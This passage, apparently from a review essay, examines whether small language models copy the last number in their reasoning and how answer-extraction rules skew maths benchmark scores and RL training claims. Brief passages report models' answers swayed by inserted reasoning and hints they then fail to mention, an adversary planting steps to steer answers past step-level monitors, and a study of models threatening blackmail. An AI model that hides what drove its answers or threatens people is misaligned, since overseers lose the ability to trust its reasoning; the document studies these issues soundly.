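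GSM8K is old enough that its problems may be in a model's training data, so Liu used GSM-Symbolic, which generates new problems in the style of GSM8K by changing the numbers in templates. After Liu shuffled the steps, Qwen kept 73 percent of its accuracy and Llama 81 percent, close to the 68 and 83 percent on GSM8K. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain why the models keep most of their accuracy when the steps are shuffled.

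However, shuffling tests copying less directly than a distractor does. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of reasoning written by models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, no model lost more than half a point, even though shuffling can move the final line anywhere in the text. A model can evidently tolerate disordered steps without relying on the last position.

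Liu repeated the number-corruption experiment on 300 problems from SVAMP, a collection of simpler arithmetic word problems, which makes it a closer replication. Compared with corrupting every number, keeping the gold answer and corrupting the rest raised accuracy by 100 points for Qwen and 99 for Llama. Gemma gained 60.3 points, but it often failed on the unaltered text. Keeping the answer step at the end of a shuffled chain improved accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 18 to 30 on GSM8K. Liu suggests that SVAMP's wording contains other clues to the answer.

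The pattern weakened on two non-arithmetic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. Both tasks ask the model to choose one of three options, so guessing would score 33.3 percent. Shuffling the steps had these effects on accuracy:

| Task | Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Qwen | 89.5 | 39.5 |
| Logical deduction | Llama | 43.1 | 9.2 |
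| Tracking shuffled objects | Qwen | 88.7 | 58.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Llama | 71.9 | 35.9 |

The order of the steps clearly matters more in the BIG-Bench Hard tasks than in GSM8K. Liu had predicted this, reasoning that the shortcut needs a number to copy. But the tasks also require a different kind of reasoning, and Liu did not plant a wrong letter at the end to test copying directly. Garcia ran such a test with words on 150 commonsense questions and found that the wrong final answer was followed 76 percent of the time. Copying can therefore occur without numbers, and the drop on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks may mean only that shuffling destroys information they need.

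### Problems with the design

A model would seldom finish a correct calculation and then write "Therefore, the answer is 45," so its response to such text may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this problem in simulated situations where a model could threaten to expose private information. Handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning changed the model's decisions less, and less consistently, than sentences the model generated in the same context. If the same were true of arithmetic, Liu's edits would understate the influence of the last number. But decisions about blackmail are very different from word problems, so the bias could be different in arithmetic.

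Garcia addressed part of the objection by letting Qwen2.5-3B write its own reasoning and then changing the final answer. The model followed the wrong answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the reasoning came from the benchmark, a difference that could be chance. Unfamiliar reasoning was therefore not the cause, although the experimenter still wrote the wrong final sentence. Liu also found that when the models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in their reasoning about 97 percent of the time, but this would also happen if a model calculated correctly and then restated its result.

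Liu describes the inserted reasoning chains inconsistently, as human-written in one appendix and as the model's own in another. The source made little difference to the shuffling results, at least. When Liu shuffled reasoning that the models had definitely written themselves, Qwen kept 67.1 percent of its accuracy and Llama 82.1 percent, almost the same as in the main experiment.

Forcing an immediate answer may matter more than the unnatural text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed a number or an operation in one step of a solution, cut the text off there and let Gemma-2-9B continue the reasoning. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9 percent of the GSM8K continuations, and in 94.5 percent the model reached the correct answer without mentioning the error. The model had room to redo the calculation, but it was also larger than Liu's and the error came earlier,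 so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Chen and colleagues tested how much room to write before the answer can matter by giving OLMo-3.1-32B the AIME problems with no reasoning. It solved 28.3 percent when it could write freely and none when it had to continue from "Thus, the answer is". For this reason, they used forced answers to study how a model extracts an answer from existing text. Liu's copying rates likewise describe what happens once a model has reached its final answer. In a normal evaluation, a model writes its own text before the delimiter and may correct a wrong number along the way.

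Liu tested each model only on problems it had already solved, which also limits the results. This selection let Liu study why a previously correct answer changed, but it excluded more than half of the 500 problems for Llama. The models would probably complete fewer calculations on the harder problems, so Qwen's score of 39.9 percent on shortened reasoning may not hold for the full set.

A more basic problem is that Gemma's figures conflict. In the main results, Liu reports that Gemma's accuracy on the original reasoning was 60.4 percent, and attributes the low score to the way the inserted text interacts with Gemma's chat format. A table of checks lists 99.7 percent for what it labels as the same experiment. A footnote puts the benefit of keeping the gold answer at 78.9 points or more for every model, even after adding back some excluded problems. That is impossible if Gemma scored only 58.0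 percent with the gold answer kept, but it would fit the 99.7 percent figure. If 60.4 percent is right, Liu's 80 percent minimum would exclude Gemma from the corruption results too. The size of Gemma's effect is therefore uncertain, whereas Qwen and Llama scored close to 100 percent on the original reasoning in both tables.

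## Larger models and whether copying the last number is a fault

When Liu's three small models wrote their own reasoning for the same 500 GSM8K problems, their answers almost always matched the last number in that reasoning. Liu interprets this as the models using the readout shortcut in ordinary use, but they may only have been reporting the results they had reached.

### Answers that follow the model's own reasoning

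The table gives Liu's results for free responses, in percent.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 67.2 | 44.8 | 66.2 |
| Last number in the reasoning is the gold answer | 66.4 | 45.0 | 65.8 |
| Final answer equals the last number | 97.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Final answer equals the last number, wrong answers only | 94.5 | 95.7 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy when the gold answer is last | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
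| Accuracy when the gold answer is not last | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The abstract of Liu's paper gives the match among wrong answers as 95 to 96 percent, which leaves out Gemma.

The large gap between the last two rows follows almost entirely from the match rate. If the answer nearly always equals the last number, it will nearly always be right when that number is right and wrong when it isn't. Based on the percentages, Qwen's answer differed from the last number in only about 14 of 500 responses. The answer was correct in five of those, the last number was correct in one, and neither was correct in the other eight. That is very little evidence about what the model does when the two differ.

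The first two rows show that scoring the last number in the reasoning instead of the final answer would change each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A last-number rule would seldom extract the wrong answer from responses like these, so it could do little to favour copying.

Some of the match may come from the way Liu measured it. The paper doesn't state how the program extracted the final answer from a free response. If a response ends with "48 + 24 = 72" and has no delimiter, a last-number fallback would take 72 as the final answer. Since 72 is also the last number in the reasoning, the two would match automatically. This can't have happened in every response, since 2.6 to 4 percent didn't match, but the paper doesn't report how many responses contained a delimiter. Llama also solved 45.6 percent of the same problems in the main experiments, against 44.8 percent here,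 even though it always picked the most probable token in both. A different prompt, length limit or extraction rule could explain the gap.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of reasoning models that take images as well as text, used a method that avoids this problem. It applied the same extractor separately to the text before and after the marker that ends the model's thinking, and in some responses the two extracted answers differed.

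### Copying a result or reporting it

Suppose a model answers the question about Mike's bicycle with "3 + 7 = 10" followed by `#### 10`. The answer is wrong, but it matches the last number in the working because that number is the result of the working. A pupil who made the same mistake could write the same text, and it would not show that the pupil had ignored the working.

Liu replies that if the models computed an answer and then wrote it down, wrong answers would be spread over other numbers in the reasoning. That prediction fits a model that works out its answer separately from the text, but when a model calculates in the text, an early mistake carries through to the last line and from there into the answer. The match between wrong answers and the last number is therefore evidence against a separate, hidden calculation, but not against the model honestly reporting the result of its written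 calculation, which would produce the same match.

Small models seem to calculate as they write. When Garcia stopped models partway through their reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B performed much like the 3B model, with accuracy of 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after three and 49 percent after the full chain. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only about 4 percent after the first step. In a related test, Garcia supplied longer and longer portions of a correct solution, and accuracy rose from 2 percent with no steps to 27 percent with two, 77 percent with four and 99 percent with the whole solution. The last number is therefore usually the latest result of the calculation.

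Free responses could still distinguish copying the last number from reporting the result if the model mentioned another number after reaching its result, as in "so the total is 21 for the 7 days". Liu's figures don't isolate such responses. When the gold answer isn't the last number, it may have appeared earlier in the reasoning or not at all, and the paper reports one accuracy figure for both cases. Splitting that figure would only require a second pass over the stored responses.

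Whether copying is a fault also depends on the standard. Liu calls a readout faithful when the answer depends on the intermediate steps, and unfaithful when it depends on surface features such as the last number, so a model that calculates perfectly in writing and then copies its result has an unfaithful readout. The definition is consistent, since Liu makes no claim about what the models compute while writing, but it makes "unfaithful" a much milder criticism than it sounds. Copying does harm when the last number is not the result of the working, for instance when it is a stray quantity or someone has inserted it.

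The same distinction limits Liu's warning about oversight. Some training methods and monitors evaluate each step of a model's reasoning, and Liu argues that in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters the steps are only weakly connected to the answer. That is true at the readout, but if the steps produced the last number, a bad step still makes a wrong answer more likely, so detecting it is useful. The warning is stronger for Liu's other example, in which an adversary writes sensible-looking steps and uses the last number to give a different answer.

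### Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters

Liu repeated the distractor test on larger versions of two of the models, using up to 200 problems. Qwen2.5-7B copied the planted number 9.5 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B copied it between 4.5 and 31.7 percent of the time, depending on whether the number was one away from the gold answer or random. The small versions had copied such numbers 87 to 95 percent of the time.

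Both larger models still depended on finding the correct answer in the text. With every number corrupted, they scored about 1 percent. Restoring only the correct answer raised Qwen to 95 percent and Llama to about 80. Restoring the correct steps as well brought both to 100 percent. Wrong steps therefore lowered the larger Llama's score by about 20 points, compared with half a point for the 1B version, so the steps evidently influence the larger model's readout. Liu treats these results as preliminary because they come from only two models.

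Garcia got a very different result with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model followed a wrong final answer 59 percent of the time in one format and 100 percent of the time in another with a more strongly worded ending. Part of the difference is probably because Liu left the step with the correct answer in place, while Garcia replaced the sentence that stated it.

The 100 percent also depends on Garcia's extraction rule, which ignores the sign of the number. Under a strict rule, the model followed the wrong answer 30 percent of the time, so most of its outputs must have been the planted number with the sign reversed. Accuracy was zero or close to it under both rules, so the wrong ending clearly stopped the model from giving the right answer.

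In Garcia's tests the effect was weaker in most of the larger models:

| Model | Followed the wrong answer (%) | Gave the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 52 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 94 |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B followed the wrong answer more often than the 3B model, which did so 63 percent of the time. The models also differ in family and sometimes in prompt format. The 32B model could finish the calculation itself, which gave it a basis for rejecting a wrong total. It solved all 100 problems when Garcia replaced the answer sentence with a neutral one, and it solved 30 percent from the question alone, compared with 5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

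Liu tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write long reasoning, on 180 problems. It copied the distractor 70.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 63.6 to 76.8), less often than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Correct steps added only 3.3 points once the gold answer was present. Liu concludes that training with reinforcement learning doesn't teach a model to use its intermediate steps when it gives its final answer.

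The comparison can't support that conclusion. DeepSeek made the model by distillation, fine-tuning it on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, but trained the small model only to imitate its output. The small model also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, rather than from the general Qwen model that Liu compares it with. Either difference could have changed how often it copies. Garcia's result for the 7B distilled model suggests the opposite. That model followed the wrong answer 98 percent of the time, more often than Qwen2.5-7B did in the format where Qwen2.5-7B scored 59 percent.

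### Shuffled and masked reasoning in the largest models

Chen and colleagues studied the readout in OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B. Each model first wrote its reasoning for the 30 AIME 2025 problems (ten times each), 408 programming problems from CodeElo, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The researchers then altered the reasoning and made the same model answer immediately. A separate call to a language model judged the mathematics and science answers, and test cases judged the programs, so no last-number rule affects the scores.

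This is how accuracy changed when they put the lines of the reasoning in random order:

| Test | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 91.3 → 90.9 | 88.7 → 89.7 |
| CodeElo | 55.9 → 46.3 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 63.5 → 61.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.1 → 55.6 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 |

Chen and colleagues write that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than 0.5 points across all three models and all three domains. Their results support this only for AIME. On CodeElo the losses were 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points, and OLMo also lost 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. The two smallest losses could be due to chance, given standard errors of up to 2.5 points on CodeElo and 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but OLMo's loss on CodeElo is too large to dismiss as chance. Reasoning about a program often includes draft code, which probably makes less sense with its lines out of order.

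The AIME result does rule out the simplest form of copying for these models. One printed example asks for a sum of number bases, and the answer is 70. The reasoning has about 30 lines, 26 of which contain a number, and 70 is the last number in seven of those. After a random shuffle, each of the 26 lines is equally likely to supply the last number, so a model that always copied it would be right about a quarter of the time. GPT-OSS stayed above 90 percent on the whole test.

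Tolerance of shuffling doesn't show that a model follows the reasoning, though. Several of the seven lines state the answer outright, as in "Thus answer 70", so a model could find it from the wording or the repetition. Such repetition is common. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer, and much of it was checking and rephrasing. GSM8K solutions are far shorter and repeat the answer less, which may be why shuffling hurt Liu's models more.

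Masking, which replaces chosen characters with a block symbol, helps narrow down the explanation. Chen and colleagues tried these changes on GPT-OSS with the AIME problems:

| Change to the reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| All letters masked | 96.0 |
| All letters masked, lines shuffled | 90.6 |
| All letters masked, lines shuffled, question removed | 54.0 |
| Correct answer masked | 73.3 |
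| Correct answer masked, lines shuffled | 71.3 |
| All digits masked | 0.0 |

The model still scored 90.6 percent with the letters masked and the lines shuffled, which left it no answer-like wording or reliable last position to use. It must have used the numbers themselves, either by picking the one that recurs or by following the arithmetic. Removing the question as well lowered the score by another 36.6 points, which suggests that the model was relating the numbers to the problem rather than just counting how often each appeared.

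Masking the correct answer wherever it appeared lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model often relied on seeing it. But the model still solved 73.3 percent of the problems without it. It may have had little left to work out. In the example about number bases, the masked text would still contain "21+49", and the model would only have to add. The score of zero with every digit masked is less informative than it seems, because that masking hides both the answer and the calculations that lead to it.

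Attention patterns also suggest that reasoning models use more than the end of their reasoning. These models usually write a short solution after they finish thinking, and *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) traced which parts of the thinking each word of that solution attends to. As the solution progressed, attention moved from early steps to later ones. However, attention alone doesn't establish what caused the answer, and the words that stated the final result attended mostly to the later steps, a pattern that copying would also produce.

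### False answers in the reasoning and right answers that go unused

To test whether GPT-OSS simply picks the most frequent candidate, Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into its AIME reasoning, up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Reasoning | No false answers | Three times as many false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 | 91.3 |
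| Letters removed | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| Lines shuffled, letters removed | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy stayed at 83.3 percent, and its introduction reports 91.3 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is for text with the letters removed and the lines shuffled, and the second is for the original text. Neither passage mentions the condition in which the false answers lowered accuracy. When the lines were shuffled but the words were kept, accuracy fell with each increase in the number of false answers, by 4.6 points in all. This may be because shuffling obscured which conclusion came from the working, while the inserted sentences still presented a number as the answer. If the researchers removed the letters after inserting those sentences, only the number 123 would have been left of each one, and Liu's small models also copied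 bare numbers much less often.

The results are good evidence against a rule of picking the most frequent answer, but weaker evidence about the last position, because the paper doesn't state where in the reasoning the false sentences went. The false answer was also 123 for every problem, so it had no connection to the working around it. Liu and Garcia put a wrong answer directly before the readout, which is a different and probably harder test.

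Other insertions do sway large reasoning models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints in the reasoning of three such models, and the hints reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. When asked about the changed answers, the models failed to mention the most extreme hints more than 90 percent of the time. A hint that reads like part of the reasoning may be harder to reject than a repeated sentence about 123.

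A model's final answer can also differ from the conclusion of its reasoning when nobody has edited that reasoning. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, some models reached a wrong answer in their thinking and then gave the right one, typically after restarting the task and answering from the image. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the reverse in Qwen3-32B, which under adversarial pressure sometimes reached the correct option in its reasoning on a multiple-choice question and then gave a wrong letter. In 83.8 percent of these cases, the correct option was still the most probable one immediately before the letter. Copying the reasoning's conclusion would have produced the right answer in these cases. But when the researchers used that conclusion to correct final answers more generally, overall accuracy fell because the corrections introduced more errors than they fixed.

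## Regrading the same maths responses under different rules

A regrading audit measures how much a score depends on the grader. Researchers score the same stored responses under different rules and compare the results. Because the responses don't change, any difference in the score comes from the grader.

Verma graded one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to the GSM8K test questions under different rules. Accuracy was 90.37 percent under a rule that takes the last number, 87.87 percent under a rule that reads the number after `####`, and 54.59 percent under a loose rule that searches for answer phrases and equals signs.

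The committed answers are the same under every rule, so two scores can differ only through false credit (*F*) and missed credit (*M*). The difference is

$$(F_1 - F_2) - (M_1 - M_2).$$

A higher score can therefore mean that a rule misses fewer right answers or that it gives more false credit, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Regrading can measure how far a score depends on where a model writes its answer, but it can't detect the readout shortcut, because identical text gets the same score whether the model calculated the number or copied it.

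Two rules can grade the same response differently because they look for the answer in different places, or because only one of them treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Only the first cause is positional. It accounts for most disagreements on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. Both causes matter on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems whose answers include fractions, roots and algebraic expressions.

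### Three scores for one set of Qwen3 responses

The post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) tries to separate the two causes. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered each MATH-500 problem eight times, which gave 4,000 responses per model. The post also uses the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. The prompt required a last line consisting of "Answer:" and the answer. But Qwen3 was trained to put final answers in `\boxed{}`, and it often wrote the box and omitted the "Answer:" line.

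The authors scored these responses in three ways:

- The answer-line rule searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:". It tidies the notation and then requires the characters to match the gold answer exactly.
- The box-fallback rule does the same, but reads `\boxed{}` if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checking library, has its own extraction step and uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

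| Model and test | Answer line only | With box fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

Accepting boxed answers raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score by 59.6 points. The grader still compared answers with the gold answer in the same way, so the whole gain comes from where it looked for them. Little of the gain is likely to be false credit, because Qwen3 puts its final answer in the box.

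The post attributes the next 18.2 points to recognising equivalent answers. Exact matching had rejected 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8, for example. But Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which could account for some of the gain. Switching to it added 18.2 and 22.8 points on MATH-500 but only 1.3 to 3.3 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and symbolic comparison has little to correct. Equivalence therefore probably explains most of the MATH-500 gain.

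Symbolic comparison can also give false credit. In one of the post's examples, it accepts *x*² − 2*x* + 1 because this equals the gold answer, (*x* − 1)². If the problem had asked the model to factorise *x*² − 2*x* + 1, the model could have earned the point by copying the expression from the question.

The same group had earlier tried to measure the problem by changing the prompt, which is harder to interpret. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models without their long thinking mode. They compared a prompt that asked for a boxed answer with one that asked for an "Answer:" line, and scored the responses to each with the matching extraction rule. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 81.0 percent with the boxed format and 39.1 percent with the "Answer:" line.

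Part of that loss came from correct answers that the rule missed. Across MATH-500 and both AIME tests, 18.1 percent of the 4B model's responses to the "Answer:" prompt had the correct answer in a box that the rule didn't check. Counting these responses as correct would raise accuracy from 35.6 to 53.7 percent, but the model scored about 75 percent on the same problems with the box prompt. For Qwen3-32B, such responses accounted for only 2.7 points of a gap of about 28.

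Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar instruction made the models reason worse. They may be right, but the "Answer:" condition also used exact matching, while the box condition used a more tolerant comparison. Some of the remaining loss could therefore come from correct answers marked wrong for their notation. Regrading avoids this problem because it doesn't change the responses.

### How compression training changed the scores

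The differences reported in the scorer post turned up during work on CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*). A copy of the model, instructed to be concise, acts as the teacher, and the model is trained to imitate the teacher's word choices without the instruction. The method needs no gold answers. After 100 steps, Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 response had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

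Whether its mathematics had improved depended on the grader:

| Model | Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer line only | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | With box fallback | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer line only | 35.05 | 84.17 | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | With box fallback | 71.73 | 84.55 | +12.8 |
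| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53 | 91.00 | −3.5 |

When Qwen3 writes more concisely, it drops decorative notation before content. For example, it may write a fraction as plain 1/2 where it used to typeset it in LaTeX, a language for mathematical formatting. Exact matching handles the simpler form better, which would explain the rise under the box-fallback rule. The trained model also follows the prompt more closely, often writing "Answer:" with no box.

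*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the 66-point jump mainly to the simpler notation, but the new location appears to have mattered more. Before training, reading the box added 59.6 points to the 8B model's score. Afterwards it added only 0.7, because nearly every answer that the box-fallback rule could credit was now on the "Answer:" line.

Math-Verify's score fell for a related reason. With its standard settings, it recognises numbers and simple arithmetic outside a box but misses many other answers, such as the name "Evelyn", a multiple-choice letter or a fraction written without LaTeX markers. The authors therefore added a second pass, which puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify again. A response counts as correct if either pass accepts it.

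This dual-pass scorer recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the 14B model's, raising their scores to about 96.2 and 96.5 percent. It added at most 0.73 points to the untrained models' scores. Under this scorer, the 8B model lost less than one point in training, and the 14B model gained between 1.2 and 1.9 points. The 14B model's apparent 3.5-point loss was entirely due to answer extraction. FriendliAI's *CRISP Qwen3 8B v2*, a model page with later results, lists 95.7 percent on MATH-500 both before and after training.

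The dual-pass scorer accepts a match from either pass, so a response that boxes 12 and then writes "Answer: 15" counts as correct whether the gold answer is 12 or 15. The post doesn't report how often the two passes found different answers.

The authors recommend using one rule for both the original and the trained model. That prevents an obvious error, such as comparing 78.15 percent under the box fallback with 93.00 percent under Math-Verify and reporting a gain of 15 points. But using one rule isn't enough, since each row of the table already does so and whether training appears to help still varies from row to row. The rule must also extract both models' answers equally well.

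CRISP is useful evidence because its training objective doesn't reward correct answers. A score under a positional rule can rise by 66 points without anyone optimising for that rule. Training and scoring weren't fully separate, though, because CRISP used the dual-pass scorer to filter the responses generated during training, which may have influenced their format.

### Strict and flexible scores on GSM8K

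The effect of an answer's position is easier to isolate on GSM8K because equivalent notation matters less there. The table compares strict and flexible scores, in percent, on the same responses. Strict scoring requires a marker such as `####`, while flexible scoring usually takes the last number. In the last two rows, flexible scoring takes the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise.

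| Source | Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| *zip2zip++* | Phi-3.5-mini | 37 | 75 |
| *zip2zip++* | Phi-3.5-mini with zip2zip | 4 | 36 |
| *zip2zip++* | Phi-3.5-mini with zip2zip++ | 22 | 68 |
| *zip2zip++* | 14B baseline | 66 | 49 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 11.1 | 70.8 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B after training | 75.4 | 75.4 |

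The Phi-3.5-mini results come from *zip2zip++* (2026), a study of methods that let a model handle text in fewer tokens. The strict rule extracts few answers from the compressed models' responses because they rarely reproduce the required template. The zip2zip++ method loses 15 points under strict scoring and 7 under flexible scoring, while the older zip2zip method loses 33 under strict scoring and 39 under flexible scoring. The gap between strict and flexible scores therefore varies from model to model.

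The 14B baseline shows the opposite problem. In 275 of its 1,319 responses, the last number wasn't the marked answer, so the last-number rule scored it 17 points lower than the strict rule did. The researchers then adopted the combined rule, which takes the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise. This raised the baseline from 49 to 70 percent and changed no other model's score by more than half a point. If they had kept the plain last-number rule, any method compared with that baseline would have had an unearned advantage of about 21 points.

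*vSkipper* used the same combination, and in its audit the marked number was wrong while the last number was right in at most 0.61 percent of any model's responses. A combined rule still relies on a guess when the marker is missing, which can happen more often in one version of a model than in another. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* compared one model under three ways of storing its internal data. Strict extraction failed on 227 to 266 of the test responses, depending on the storage method, while flexible extraction failed on at most one. A difference of 39 unreadable responses could easily be mistaken for a difference in arithmetic ability. Under flexible scoring, two of the methods scored almost the same, with 816 and 818 correct answers.

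Verma also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same software and 512-token limit, and reported a "strict" accuracy of 92.04 percent, higher than any of the three regraded scores. The prompt or the meaning of "strict" must have differed, so two results aren't necessarily comparable just because both are labelled "strict".

Checking which rule grades more accurately requires reading the responses. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, had human readers do this for part of their data. They had trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward that required the answer after `####`. The model's score rose by 64.3 points under the strict rule but by only 4.6 under the combined rule. Before training, the model had often given the right number without the marker.

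Two non-author annotators recorded the answer each response committed to before they saw the gold answer. From these labels, Chang and colleagues estimated that correct committed answers rose by 2.1 to 4.8 points, a range that reflects responses whose answer remained unclear. The study used only 625 human-read responses across three experiments, and the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −27 to +30 points. The labels show that the strict gain was too large by at least 33.9 points, but they can't establish that the model improved.

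With the original prompt, the untrained model scored 59.7 points lower under the strict rule than under the combined one. Rephrasing the request cut the gap to 16.3 points, and adding one solved example cut it to 13.2. A training gain measured from the original prompt would therefore include much format learning that a single example could have supplied.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest regrading of maths results took place in February 2025, when Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's MATH-Hard test contained 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the model had to end its response with "Final answer is", its answer and "I hope it is correct."

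Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures in extracting, parsing and comparing answers. The old grader often extracted nothing when a model didn't use the expected sentence, even if the response ended "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". It could also misread the answers it extracted. It reduced the equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 to 0, and it couldn't interpret intervals, matrices or "100%". Even the comparison could fail, as when it rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3. Only the extraction failures depended on where or how the model presented its answer.

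Replacing the grader with Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 problems per model, but the gains varied widely between models. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put answers in boxes, which the old grader couldn't read. By subject, the largest average gains were 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra. Hugging Face attributes these to the handling of sets and matrices, which is a matter of notation and equivalence. It didn't report how much of the total gain came from each cause, or how many newly accepted answers a person had checked.

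Regrading also changed the rankings. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths table, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the top four kept their places, but many other models rose by 200 places or more. Applying one rule to every model had not made the earlier ranking fair, just as it hadn't when a colon cut off GSM8K responses.

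According to a later comment under the announcement, the leaderboard is no longer active, so its corrected rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

### Training gains measured from low baselines

If a grader misses many of a model's correct answers before training, the model can seem to have improved at mathematics when it has only learned the expected format. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that this and other evaluation problems had inflated the results of prominent reinforcement-learning papers. They examined seven papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Qwen's official releases or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score from Qwen or the standardised tests.

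Chandak and colleagues took their standardised scores from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which concluded that many recent findings in the field don't hold up under careful re-evaluation. They compared published scores rather than regrading the seven papers' responses, so the scores could differ because of the prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), the length limit or the number of solved examples, as well as the extraction rule.

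The best-documented case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them unrelated to correctness. They reported large gains on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4 percent, but the standardised score for the same untrained model was 64.3 percent. The last column below shows the scores after training minus that higher baseline.

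| Reward given for | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

After regrading, about half of the gain from correct rewards remains, along with a little under a third of the gain from random ones. The gain from rewarding the use of a box disappears. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, which summarises the work using slightly different early figures, estimates the remaining gains at roughly 15, 10, 5 and 0 points. Baobao Algorithm Notes' second-hand account of the other papers, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, describes one case directly relevant to GSM8K. A method that rewarded confidence appeared to help, but the untrained model did better than the trained one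 when it could put its answer in a box.

Subtracting a higher baseline assumes that the trained model wouldn't also benefit from the better setup. Results from Shao and colleagues give this assumption some support. They repeated the training with several prompts, and three of them led to similar final scores despite different starting scores. The better prompts seem to have given the model gains before training that it would otherwise have got from training.

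*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a June 2025 follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, attributes the conflicting baselines to the model's extreme sensitivity to prompts and maintains that the main results hold across several prompts. The paper published with the post also questions whether format explains the low starting score. The table gives the paper's figures for the untrained model. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the accuracy among responses the grader could read, assuming that it marked all the others wrong.

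| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable responses | Accuracy among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
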